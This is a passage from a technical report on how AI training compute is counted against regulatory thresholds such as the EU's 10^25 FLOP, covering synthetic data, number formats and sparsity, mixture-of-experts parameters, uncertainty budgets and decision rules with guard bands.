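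How to count compute is less clear when a provider fine-tunes one base model into several variants. All the variants belong to the same model's lifecycle, so a literal reader might add up their fine-tuning compute even though no variant received all of it. Counting along each branch separately would fit the purpose of the threshold better. The Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little.

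### One project under five definitions

Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An older, larger model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text for the new model, and the company keeps a tenth of that text. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates answers using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the best of them takes 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Discarded experiments use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table gives each contribution in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 units.

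| Activity | EU guidelines | JRC study's rule | Industry principles | SB 53 wording | Everything upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | 0 | 0 or 2.0 | 0 or 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 or 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training on those answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Training the parent model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
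| Discarded experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **10.9** | **8.9** | **7.4–10.9** | **8.9–10.9** | **33.9** |
| **Above 10^25?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Depends** | **Depends** | **Yes** |

The last column follows Casper and colleagues. The industry principles and SB 53 have ranges because neither addresses generated data. This is definitional uncertainty in the strict sense, because the company knows exactly what it did. California's actual threshold is ten times higher, but a project ten times larger would produce the same split.

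Small changes in the facts move the totals across the threshold. Under the EU guidelines, the model is above it only because discarded samples count. Counting only the text the company kept would give a total of 9.1 × 10^24. If the company had downloaded the same text from a public source, the total would be 8.9 × 10^24. If the parent had supplied soft labels instead of text, using the same compute, the total under the JRC study would rise to 10.9 × 10^24. The same study would let developers leave minor operations untracked if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. Generating the answers accounts for 17%, so the company could also leave this out and get a total of 7.4 × 10^24.

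The total would change most if the company had started the new model from the parent's weights instead of training it on the parent's text. The EU total would then be at least 2 × 10^25 before any new work. Because the company used only the parent's text, the parent's training adds nothing to the new model's total. But the parent itself is well above the threshold, so the EU's duties would apply to it directly if the company had placed it on the market. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it internally for processes essential to a product sold to others, which could arguably cover a parent that the company never released.

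## How do number formats and sparsity change the count?

After settling which activities count, a developer still has to decide what counts as one operation. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes far less circuitry than multiplying two 32-bit numbers, and a chip can also skip some multiplications. The European Commission counts every operation as one, whatever the format. But the format still matters for hardware-based estimates because they use the chip's peak rate, which can differ more than two-hundredfold between formats on the same chip.

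### Formats and peak rates

A number format determines how many bits a chip uses to store a number and what each bit means. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent and the rest hold the digits. FP32 has 32 bits and FP16 has 16. BF16 also has 16, with the same range as FP32 but fewer digits. π is stored as 3.1415927 in FP32, 3.140625 in FP16, 3.25 in the usual form of FP8, and 3 in FP4, which has only 15 distinct values. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. Formats this coarse work in training only because the software gives each block of values a shared scale factor, so that the few available values cover the block's range.

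A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, for the same reason that long multiplication is quicker with short numbers. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, so a chip designer can fit several narrow multipliers in the space of one wide one. The chip also moves fewer bits for each number.

A chip's peak rate depends on how many multipliers it has and how fast they run. According to NVIDIA (2024), each core of its Hopper generation can do 2,048 multiply-adds per clock cycle in FP16 and 4,096 in FP8. An H100 has 132 of these cores and runs at about 1.83 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives 2,048 × 2 × 132 × 1.83 × 10^9, or 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the FP16 peak used for Llama 3.1 earlier.

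The table compares peak rates from NVIDIA's datasheet for the A100, a 2020 chip, with those from the June 2026 datasheet for its current Rubin chip. All rates are in trillions of operations per second and assume no sparsity.

| Format | A100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 19.5 | 130 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 312 | 4,000 |
| INT8 | 624 | 250 |
| FP8 | not supported | 17,500 |
| FP4 | not supported | 35,000 |

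Erben and colleagues say that halving the number of bits typically doubles the rate. That holds for the A100 between FP16 and INT8, but going from FP32 to FP16 multiplies the rate by sixteen. The FP32 figure is for the chip's general-purpose circuits, and the FP16 figure is for its specialised matrix units. On Rubin, going from FP16 to FP8 multiplies the rate by 4.4, and INT8 is seventy times slower than FP8 although both use eight bits.

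These ratios are design choices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that NVIDIA raised the FP4 rate by half from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra and gave up most of the INT8 rate in exchange. An auditor therefore has to look up the peak rate for the exact chip and format, because it can't be calculated from the number of bits.

### The wrong peak

Suppose a company trains a model in BF16 on 1,000 Rubin chips for 30 days, at 40% of the BF16 peak. The training compute is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who applies the 40% to the FP8 peak instead gets 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

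Datasheets also contain figures that assume 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores only the other two, along with their positions, and skips the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA calls the resulting rates "effective" because they count the skipped operations as though the chip had performed them. An H100 using 2:4 sparsity still does at most 989 × 10^12 real FP16 operations per second, but its advertised rate is twice that. Using the sparse figure in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B would raise the estimate from 4.5 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25 operations.

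The sparse rate is easy to use by mistake. In NVIDIA's datasheet for the DGX B300, an eight-chip server, only a footnote states that the dense rate is half the sparse rate shown. Halving doesn't work for Rubin, whose FP4 rates are 50,000 trillion operations per second sparse and 35,000 trillion dense. NVIDIA's product page labels the sparse rate "inference" and the dense rate "training", which suggests that the company doesn't expect customers to train with 2:4 sparsity. The European Commission's guidelines call for "peak theoretical performance" without mentioning format or sparsity at that point, but the Commission's examples use dense 16-bit rates.

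If a developer trains with 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters. For hardware estimates, they advise substituting the corresponding peak performance. The dense figure matches their rule. Their advice could be read as meaning the sparse figure, but that would add the skipped operations back into the total.

Using the wrong peak does not affect the total if utilisation is measured against that same peak. The company in the example reached 40% of the BF16 peak, or 3.2% of the sparse FP4 peak, and multiplying either peak by its matching utilisation gives the right total. An outsider who assumes a typical utilisation will get the wrong total from the wrong peak, and can get it wrong even with the right format. If a new format doubles the peak but memory and networking limit the speed-up to 1.4 times, utilisation falls from 40% to 28%.

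### Runs that mix formats

Training runs rarely use a single number format. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-V3's training used FP8 for most matrix multiplications but higher precision for attention, normalisation and the choice of experts. Erben and colleagues advise looking only at the matrix multiplications, because the other operations are a negligible part of the total. This does not resolve cases where the matrix multiplications themselves use several formats.

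For those runs, the right peak is an average weighted by time. Suppose 85% of a run's operations on Rubin use FP4 and 15% use BF16. For every 100 × 10^15 operations, the chip needs at least 85 ÷ 35 = 2.43 seconds for the FP4 part and 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 seconds for the BF16 part. The total is 6.18 seconds, so the combined peak is 16.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the FP4 peak for the whole run would more than double the estimate. Weighting the two peaks by their share of operations would give 30.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is nearly as far off, because the slower 15% takes up 61% of the time.

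Sometimes nobody knows how much of the computation ran in each format. A chip may be training one model in FP16 while generating text with another in FP8, and the usual utilisation figure doesn't separate the two. Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak speed for the smallest format in such cases. They accept that this may overestimate the total, because a regulator would rather catch a model unnecessarily than miss one.

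This advice can fail on newer chips. If a Rubin chip runs both INT8 and BF16 work, INT8 is the smaller format but also the slower one, and using its peak could make the estimate up to sixteen times too low. A safer rule would be to use the peak of the fastest format involved.

Choosing the right peak throughput takes care when a single multiplication combines two formats. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters of its V4 models in FP4 but multiplies them by FP8 values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that existing chips run this combination no faster than FP8 alone, so the FP8 peak is the correct one for these multiplications.

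### How far FP8 and FP4 have spread

According to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open model had used FP8 in training before DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek first tried FP8 on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of BF16 in tests on two models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still described FP16 as the industry standard, at least in public, and FP8 as promising.

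FP4 training is at an earlier stage. In 2025, NVIDIA published a method for large-scale training in NVFP4, its own version of the format (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*). Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined that method with techniques from other groups and trained two models on a trillion tokens each (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026). Compared with BF16 training, the final loss was less than 1.2% higher for a hybrid model with 8 billion parameters and less than 0.81% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

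Both runs kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16. When the team used FP4 in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training went well at first but diverged after 300 billion tokens. Weaker methods often looked better than stronger ones early on, and the rankings settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short trials are weak evidence of how a full-length run will go.

By the 6PD formula, training these models took about 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at most 1/200 of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek has used FP4 in a much larger model, V4-Pro, but it introduced FP4-aware training only after pre-training, to prepare the model for the coarser format. The published evidence therefore supports the use of FP8 in large runs, but it includes no full FP4 pre-training run near a legal threshold. Developers that keep their methods secret may well have made more progress with FP4.

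### Should every operation count the same?

In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision". The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same for both floating-point and integer operations. It argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations, although it acknowledges that the underlying workload differs. Erben and colleagues say that a model trained in FP32 performs only slightly better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations.

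Agrusa and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this argument for FP4. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, loss falls with about the 0.05 power of compute, so a 1.2% higher loss corresponds to about 21% less compute. Under Google DeepMind's 2022 formula, the difference is around a third for a model of that size. An FP4 operation therefore seems to be worth between two thirds and four fifths of a BF16 operation for training. Counting the two equally overstates FP4's value, but weighting them by their number of bits, which would make an FP4 operation worth a quarter of a BF16 one, understates it by more.

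Weighting operations by number format has precedents. American export controls on AI chips, as revised in 2023, multiplied a chip's peak rate by the number of bits so that officials could compare chips across formats. DeepSeek uses "equivalent FP8 FLOPs" to compare its models' running costs. Weighting makes sense for both purposes, but a training threshold is meant to track capability, and cost only secondarily.

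If all formats count equally, a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach as developers adopt smaller formats, so it applies to smaller companies. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 Rubin chips need 72 days to perform 10^25 operations in BF16, about 17 days in FP8 and about 8 in FP4. If operations in smaller formats count for less, the cost of reaching the threshold changes less, but the models just below it become more capable. A run of 3 × 10^25 FP4 operations is three times the EU's threshold when counted equally, but weighting by bits relative to BF16 reduces the count to 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

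Weighting by speed instead would make the total depend on the chip. An FP4 operation would count as 0.25 of a BF16 operation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips but 0.11 on Rubin, so the same run would come to 7.5 × 10^24 on Blackwell or 3.4 × 10^24 on Rubin. Weighting would also make verification harder, because the developer would need a record of which format each part of the calculation used, and an auditor would have to check it. If all formats count equally, an architecture-based estimate can be made without knowing the format.

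The EU's practice of counting operations equally at every precision doesn't clearly cover integer operations. Unlike the California and New York laws, Article 51 doesn't mention them, and the Commission's rule refers only to floating-point precision. A provider that trained in INT8 could argue that much of its work doesn't count.

### The 1-bit example

Erben and colleagues make the most extreme proposal for adjusting the count. They suggest that for BitNet, a type of model in which each parameter is either +1 or −1, the coefficient in 6PD could fall from 6 to about 0.16. A run of 10^25 operations would then count as about 2.6 × 10^23.

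Erben and colleagues base the figure on a table in *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) that estimates the energy needed for matrix multiplication with a 512-token input. On a 7-nanometre chip, an ordinary FP16 model with 30 billion parameters needs 5.21 joules for multiplications and 2.45 for additions, or 7.66 in total. A BitNet model of the same size needs 0.06 and 0.14, or 0.20 in total. Erben and colleagues give these figures in picojoules, but this doesn't affect the ratio. Dividing 7.66 by 0.20 gives 38.3, and dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

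This conversion measures energy, so its result depends on the chip's manufacturing process, unlike a count of operations. The table applies the same division to other entries from Wang and colleagues and to the 71.4-fold saving that *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) estimates for a later version with three possible parameter values.

| Comparison | Energy ratio | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP16 | 38.3 | 0.16 |
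| The same, 45 nm | 31.5 | 0.19 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP16 | 28 | 0.21 |
| 30 billion parameters, 7 nm, against FP32 | 129.6 | 0.05 |
| Later version, 7 nm, against FP16 | 71.4 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues also report the number of operations. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only keeps or flips a number's sign, so BitNet needs almost no multiplications but as many additions as before. The forward pass therefore falls from about 2 operations per parameter to about 1. The backward pass takes another 4, and BitNet keeps its gradients (the slopes it calculates there) in high precision. It also keeps a high-precision copy of every parameter, because most updates are too small to flip a sign. The coefficient is therefore between about 4 and 6, depending on the chip, which is far above 0.16. It is about 5 if the backward pass is unchanged, might be 4 on a chip that also avoids multiplying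 by +1 and −1 in the backward pass, and stays at 6 on a chip that carries out those multiplications anyway.

The lower figure also conflicts with Erben and colleagues' own advice to count the operations the chip actually performs and treat all formats alike. Wang and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to compare the cost of running models, and energy is a sensible measure of that.

So far the question is mostly theoretical. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. The report leaves models with 7 billion parameters or more to future work.

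### Active parameters in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models skip whole subnetworks instead of individual zeros. A small component called a router picks which subnetworks to use for each token. This form of sparsity is now common in large models, and it changes the count much more than 2:4 sparsity does.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Details published by DeepSeek show that most of the 1.6 trillion are in the model's experts. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or 66 million parameters in total, so all the experts together hold about 1.55 trillion. But a token uses only six of the 384 in each layer, plus the shared one, which comes to 28 billion parameters. The other 21 billion active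 parameters are in parts such as attention.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and its smaller sibling, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion. The difference between the right and wrong parameter counts is large for both:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | 6PD with active (FLOP) | 6PD with total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
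| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

Counting all of V4-Pro's parameters would put its training compute at three times California's threshold, while counting only the active ones puts it 3% below the EU's. That margin is too small to establish that the model falls under the EU threshold, because the estimate leaves out post-training and attention, although DeepSeek compresses attention heavily to reduce the compute it needs.

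The hardware method needs no adjustment for this kind of sparsity, because a chip spends no time on experts it doesn't run. The developer only has to make sure its MFU calculation also used active parameters.

The active parameter count may not be a single number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "8B/16B" activated parameters for a newer model. An outsider who knew only that entry and the number of training tokens could get two estimates of training compute that differ by a factor of two.

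## How large is the uncertainty, and what does a 30% margin allow?

The 6PD estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is 3% below the EU's threshold. With an uncertainty of 1%, the model would fall below the threshold, at least under the definition the estimate uses, but with an uncertainty of 20% it could be on either side. The uncertainty depends mostly on who does the calculation. A developer with complete logs might get it down to about 5%, while a regulator who has to guess the utilisation could be left with 60%. The EU allows providers a 30% margin of error but doesn't specify how often the true value may fall outside it.

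### Drawing up an uncertainty budget

Measurement scientists use an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each input to a calculation and how much uncertainty it adds to the result. The standard rules are in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which international measurement organisations run together. Under these rules, each input has a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the values it could reasonably have.

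Some standard uncertainties are estimated from repeated observations, which JCGM calls a Type A evaluation. Suppose an engineer compares a training run's logged speed with the tokens it processed in each of 25 separate hours, and the ratio between them has a standard deviation of 5%. The average of the 25 ratios then has a standard uncertainty of 5% ÷ √25, or 1%. This calculation requires the hours to be independent. If the same network fault slowed 20 of them, averaging would remove much less of the error.

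A Type B evaluation relies on judgement, informed by data sheets, earlier measurements or experience. When someone knows only a lower and an upper limit, JCGM treats every value in between as equally likely and divides half the range by √3 to get the standard uncertainty. A utilisation between 20% and 60% therefore has a central value of 40% and a standard uncertainty of 20 ÷ √3 = 11.5 percentage points, which is 29% of the central value. If values near the middle are more likely than those at the edges, the divisor can be √6, which reduces the standard uncertainty to 20% of the central value.

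JCGM accepts that a well-informed evaluation based on judgement (Type B) can be as reliable as a statistical one, because a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%.

The next step is to combine the inputs. In the hardware-based formula, C = N · L · H · U, the inputs are the number of chips, their running time, their peak rate and their utilisation. For a product like this, the relative variances (the squares of the relative standard uncertainties) add up, provided the inputs are independent:

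(u(C)/C)² = (u(N)/N)² + (u(L)/L)² + (u(H)/H)² + (u(U)/U)²

Squaring gives the largest uncertainty most of the weight. Two inputs with uncertainties of 10% and 2% have a combined uncertainty of 10.2%, so measuring the second input perfectly would only lower it to 10%.

If the result follows a normal distribution, an interval of one standard uncertainty on either side covers only about two thirds of the probability. Most users want a wider interval, so they multiply the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, the interval covers about 95%. JCGM requires anyone who reports an expanded uncertainty to state k, because readers need it to recover the standard uncertainty.

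### Two budgets for the same run

Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 on 8,192 H100 chips for 35 days, at an MFU of 40%. The formula gives 8,192 × 3.02 × 10^6 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40, or 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The uncertainties in the next two tables are illustrative, and both tables assume that the developer and the regulator agree on which activities count. The first table is for a developer with full logs.

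| Input | What the developer knows | Relative standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Within 1%, from job records | 0.6% | 6% |
| Running time | Within 1%, without stoppages | 0.6% | 6% |
| Peak rate | Same data-sheet figure as in the MFU | 0 | 0 |
| MFU: speed in tokens per second | 25 spot checks with a 5% scatter | 1.0% | 17% |
| MFU: operations per token | Within 3.5%, depending on the attention count | 2.0% | 71% |
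| **Combined** | | **2.4%** | **100%** |

With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 4.8%, and the interval runs from 9.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25. Even this developer can't be 95% sure that the model is below the EU's threshold.

The largest term comes from the choice between counting attention in full and counting half of it, which made a 7% difference for Llama 3.1 405B. This uncertainty is partly definitional, and better logs wouldn't reduce it. A regulator could remove it by prescribing one way of counting, which would reduce the combined standard uncertainty to 1.3%.

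The uncertainty budget doesn't cover blunders, which JCGM explicitly excludes because a review of the data should reveal large ones, and small ones can look like random variation. The NVIDIA team that compared MFU with chip counters found a job whose software had counted about three times the actual number of operations. A developer could have calculated a combined uncertainty of 2.4% for that job and still reported about three times the true figure.

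The second budget is for a regulator who knows the number and type of chips, the number format and the approximate dates. For utilisation, the regulator has only the 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models.

| Input | What the regulator knows | Relative standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Within 5% | 2.9% | 1% |
| Running time | Start and end dates, each within 3.5 days | 8.2% | 7% |
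| Peak rate | Chip type and number format | 0 | 0 |
| Utilisation | Between 20% and 60% | 28.9% | 92% |
| **Combined** | | **30.1%** | **100%** |

The central estimate is again 9.8 × 10^24, but the expanded uncertainty is now 60%, so the interval runs from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.57 × 10^25. Knowing the exact dates would reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 30.1% to 29.0%. If a regulator can ask the company for only one more number, utilisation is the most useful one to request, because learning that it was between 35% and 45% would reduce the combined standard uncertainty to 11.3%.

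Recent runs suggest the range of 20–60% may be too narrow and its centre too high. At 25%, the average across NVIDIA's 608 jobs, the estimate for the example run would be 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Correlated inputs and simulation

Relative variances add only if the inputs are independent. When two inputs are correlated, JCGM adds a term, which for a simple product is twice the product of the correlation coefficient and the two relative standard uncertainties. Suppose running time and utilisation each have an uncertainty of 7%. Together they contribute 9.9% if they are independent, 14% if their errors always go in the same direction, and nothing if the errors always cancel.

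The developer calculates the MFU by dividing by the peak rate, so an error in the peak rate causes an opposite error in the MFU, and the two cancel. The developer's uncertainty budget therefore lists zero for the peak rate.

Errors that go in the same direction make the total more uncertain than independent errors do. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the errors were independent, the total would have an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. But any error in the standard affects all ten resistors, so the uncertainty is 1 ohm. The same applies when a developer adds up the compute for ten equal training phases, each uncertain by 5%. The total is uncertain by 1.6% if the errors are independent, but by 5% if all ten calculations used the same doubtful figure for operations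 per token.

The rule for combining uncertainties is also an approximation that works best when they are small, and it produces only a standard deviation. For the regulator's budget, the standard deviation is nearly right, since an exact calculation gives 30.2% instead of 30.1%. The ±60% interval is less accurate. It comes from doubling the standard deviation, which gives about 95% coverage for a normal distribution, but here one input with a flat distribution dominates. The lower end, 3.9 × 10^24, is possible only if utilisation, running time and the number of chips are all close to their minimum.

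The committee's supplement JCGM 101 recommends simulation for such cases. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the result, repeating this perhaps a million times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For the regulator's budget, it runs from about 5.0 × 10^24 to 1.53 × 10^25.

Simulation also helps when an input has separate possible values instead of a range. For example, the regulator may not know whether the company used BF16 or FP8, and the H100's peak rate is twice as high in FP8. The simulated results then form two overlapping groups, centred on 9.8 × 10^24 and 1.96 × 10^25. Their average, 1.47 × 10^25, isn't the best estimate for either format.

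### What "within 30%" means

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues warned that both calculation methods only approximate the real number of operations, partly because drivers and compilers change what the chips execute. They suggested allowing a margin of error but didn't propose a figure. The European Commission lets providers use any method, so long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate within an "overall error margin" of 30% of the reported estimate. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and the associated uncertainties.

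The reference to judgement is reasonable, since every uncertainty budget involves some. But the Commission gives no coverage probability, so a provider could take "within 30%" to mean almost always, 19 times out of 20, or more often than not. The table uses JCGM's conversion factors to show what each reading implies for a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It assumes a normal distribution except in the third row.

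| How often the true value is within 30% | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the model is above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 12% | 17% |
| 95% of the time | 15% | 23% |
| Always, with every value equally likely | 17% | 31% |
| Two times in three | 30% | 36% |
| Half the time | 44% | 40% |

Interpreting the 30% margin at a 95% confidence level would fit common practice in measurement, and the Commission could make this interpretation explicit by adding "with a coverage factor of 2" to the guidelines.

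Even if the true value always lies within the margin, many reports would be inconclusive, because the true value can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported one. A model is clearly below the 10^25 threshold if its reported compute is less than about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 / 1.3), and clearly above it if its reported compute is more than about 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 / 0.7). A model with reported compute between these two figures could be on either side of the threshold, and the upper figure is nearly twice the lower one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24, is well within this range.

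The 30% margin is generous for finished runs. The developer in the example meets it easily, with an expanded uncertainty of 4.8%. The regulator has an expanded uncertainty of 60% and would have to know utilisation to within about 8.5 percentage points to reduce it to 30%. The Commission justifies the margin by the difficulty of precise estimates, for example before training is complete. That is a good reason for a wide margin on forecasts, but a developer with ordinary job records should be able to estimate compute much more precisely after the run.

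The Commission also asks providers to give the total in their notification to two significant figures. A report of 1.1 × 10^25 can therefore mean anything from 1.05 to 1.15 × 10^25. Rounding alone adds a standard uncertainty of 2.6%, slightly more than everything in the developer's uncertainty budget combined. A provider that calculates 1.02 × 10^25 has to notify, but would report 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't show that the model is above the threshold. Reporting a third digit would solve this with no extra work.

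The Commission's rule also does not require providers to correct errors they already know about. JCGM assumes that people correct a result for every significant effect they recognise before they state its uncertainty. Suppose the 6PD formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 for a model, and a detailed count that includes attention is 7% higher, as it was for Llama 3.1 405B, at 1.03 × 10^25. Both figures are accurate within 30%, but only the higher one leads to a notification. Under JCGM's approach, the provider would have to report the higher figure, because the missing 7% is a known error rather than an uncertainty.

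### The Commission's Model B

The Commission's examples show how much can depend on an assumed utilisation. Model B, the image generator from the earlier hardware calculation, was trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. Its total is about 10^23 FLOP, which is also the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but this total assumes 50% utilisation rather than using a measured value.

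At full speed, the chips would have performed 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 = 2.16 × 10^23 operations. The table shows that total multiplied by different utilisations.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 × 10^22 | No |
| 30% | 6.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^22 | No |
| 50% | 1.08 × 10^23 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.30 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model B exceeds 10^23 if utilisation is above 46.3%. Using the A100's data-sheet peak of 3.12 × 10^14 instead of the rounded value lowers that threshold to 44.5%. If every utilisation between 20% and 60% is equally likely, the chance that Model B is above 10^23 is about one in three.

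Utilisation is just as uncertain for Model H, a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, but its total is above the 10^23 threshold at both 50% utilisation (about 6.6 × 10^23) and 20% (2.6 × 10^23). Of the Commission's eight examples, B and C (1.3 × 10^23) are within 30% of the threshold. Model A, at 7.5 × 10^22, would remain just below it even with 30% added (9.75 × 10^22).

The Commission uses these examples to illustrate the formulas and explain its choice of 10^23, not to classify individual models. A wrong answer also has milder consequences at 10^23 than at 10^25. The 10^23 figure is only an indication, and a model's range of abilities can override it in either direction. At 10^25, the AI Act itself creates a legal presumption, and the provider has the burden of rebutting it.

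### Decision rules and who bears the risk

A regulator still has to classify models whose interval includes the threshold. In a companion guide on conformity assessment, JCGM (2012) begins by calculating the probability that the true value is within a limit. For an upper limit T, an estimate y and a standard uncertainty u, it is

p = Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. For the developer with full logs, T is 10 × 10^24, y is 9.8 × 10^24 and u is 0.235 × 10^24. This gives z = 0.85 and a probability of about 80% that the model is below the threshold. For the regulator with rough information, it is about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss.

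A decision rule specifies what to do with such a result. Under simple acceptance, which JCGM also calls "shared risk", the regulator compares the estimate with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty. The developer's model, at 9.8 × 10^24, counts as below. If the true value is above the threshold, a powerful model escapes the safety duties and the public bears the consequences. If an estimate is slightly above the threshold but the true value is slightly below, the developer carries out evaluations and reporting that the law didn't require. Very close to the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision approaches 50%.

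A guard band shifts the enforcement threshold away from the legal limit to protect one side from measurement error. In speed enforcement, it protects the driver. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. Some drivers who were going 104 km/h will not be ticketed. For training compute, a guard band above the threshold would protect developers and leave the public with most of the risk.

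A guard band below the threshold exempts a model only if its measured compute is clearly below the threshold, so developers bear most of the risk. JCGM notes that a guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty, with k = 2, limits the chance of wrongly passing any one item to 2.3%. The table shows where the duties would start under each rule for a threshold of 10^25. The figures for 60% are rough because that distribution is far from normal.

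| Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) | Guard band below | Simple acceptance | Guard band above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (developer with logs) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 30% (EU margin) | 7.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.43 × 10^25 |
| 60% (regulator with rough data) | 6.2 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

The choice of rule also affects how carefully developers measure. With a guard band below the threshold, a developer that reduces its uncertainty from 30% to 4.8% can use about 24% more compute before the duties start. With a guard band above the threshold, the developer with the worst records can use the most compute before the duties start, so a regulator that adopts this rule needs to cap the uncertainty it will accept.

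The EU's rule appears to be simple acceptance with such a cap. The Commission tells providers to notify if their estimate meets the threshold, and otherwise to keep monitoring their compute. It doesn't tell them to add or subtract the 30% first. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 therefore has to notify, although the true value could be as low as 7.7 × 10^24, while one that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't, although the true value could be as high as 1.24 × 10^25. Inspectors of measuring instruments often use a similar rule with a tighter cap. In JCGM's example, the expanded uncertainty of their measurement may be at most a third of the error they allow the instrument.

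The Commission can later correct some wrong classifications by designating an unreported model or accepting a provider's argument that its model is an exception. The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument.

A regulator could also ask questions on fairly weak evidence and impose fines only on strong evidence. Food laboratories use a similar two-stage approach when they test for nandrolone, a banned growth hormone. They treat a sample as suspect when they are 95% sure it exceeds the limit, and then run a confirmation test. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. With the rough data in the second budget, an estimate of 7 × 10^24 would be enough to justify a request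 for utilisation figures, but far from enough for a fine.

A regulator will misclassify more models if more of them are near the threshold. JCGM gives the example of a factory that makes 100 resistors, 90 of which meet the specification. With a small guard band, inspection rejects nine of the ten bad resistors, but also seven good ones. Most of the mistakes involve resistors close to the limits. If developers plan their runs to finish just under 10^25, more models will be so close to the threshold that a 30% margin can't separate those above it from those below, and the same rule will produce more errors.

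### Forecasts before training

Providers may have to notify the Commission before any training logs exist. The Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify if they can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. The Commission doesn't specify what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

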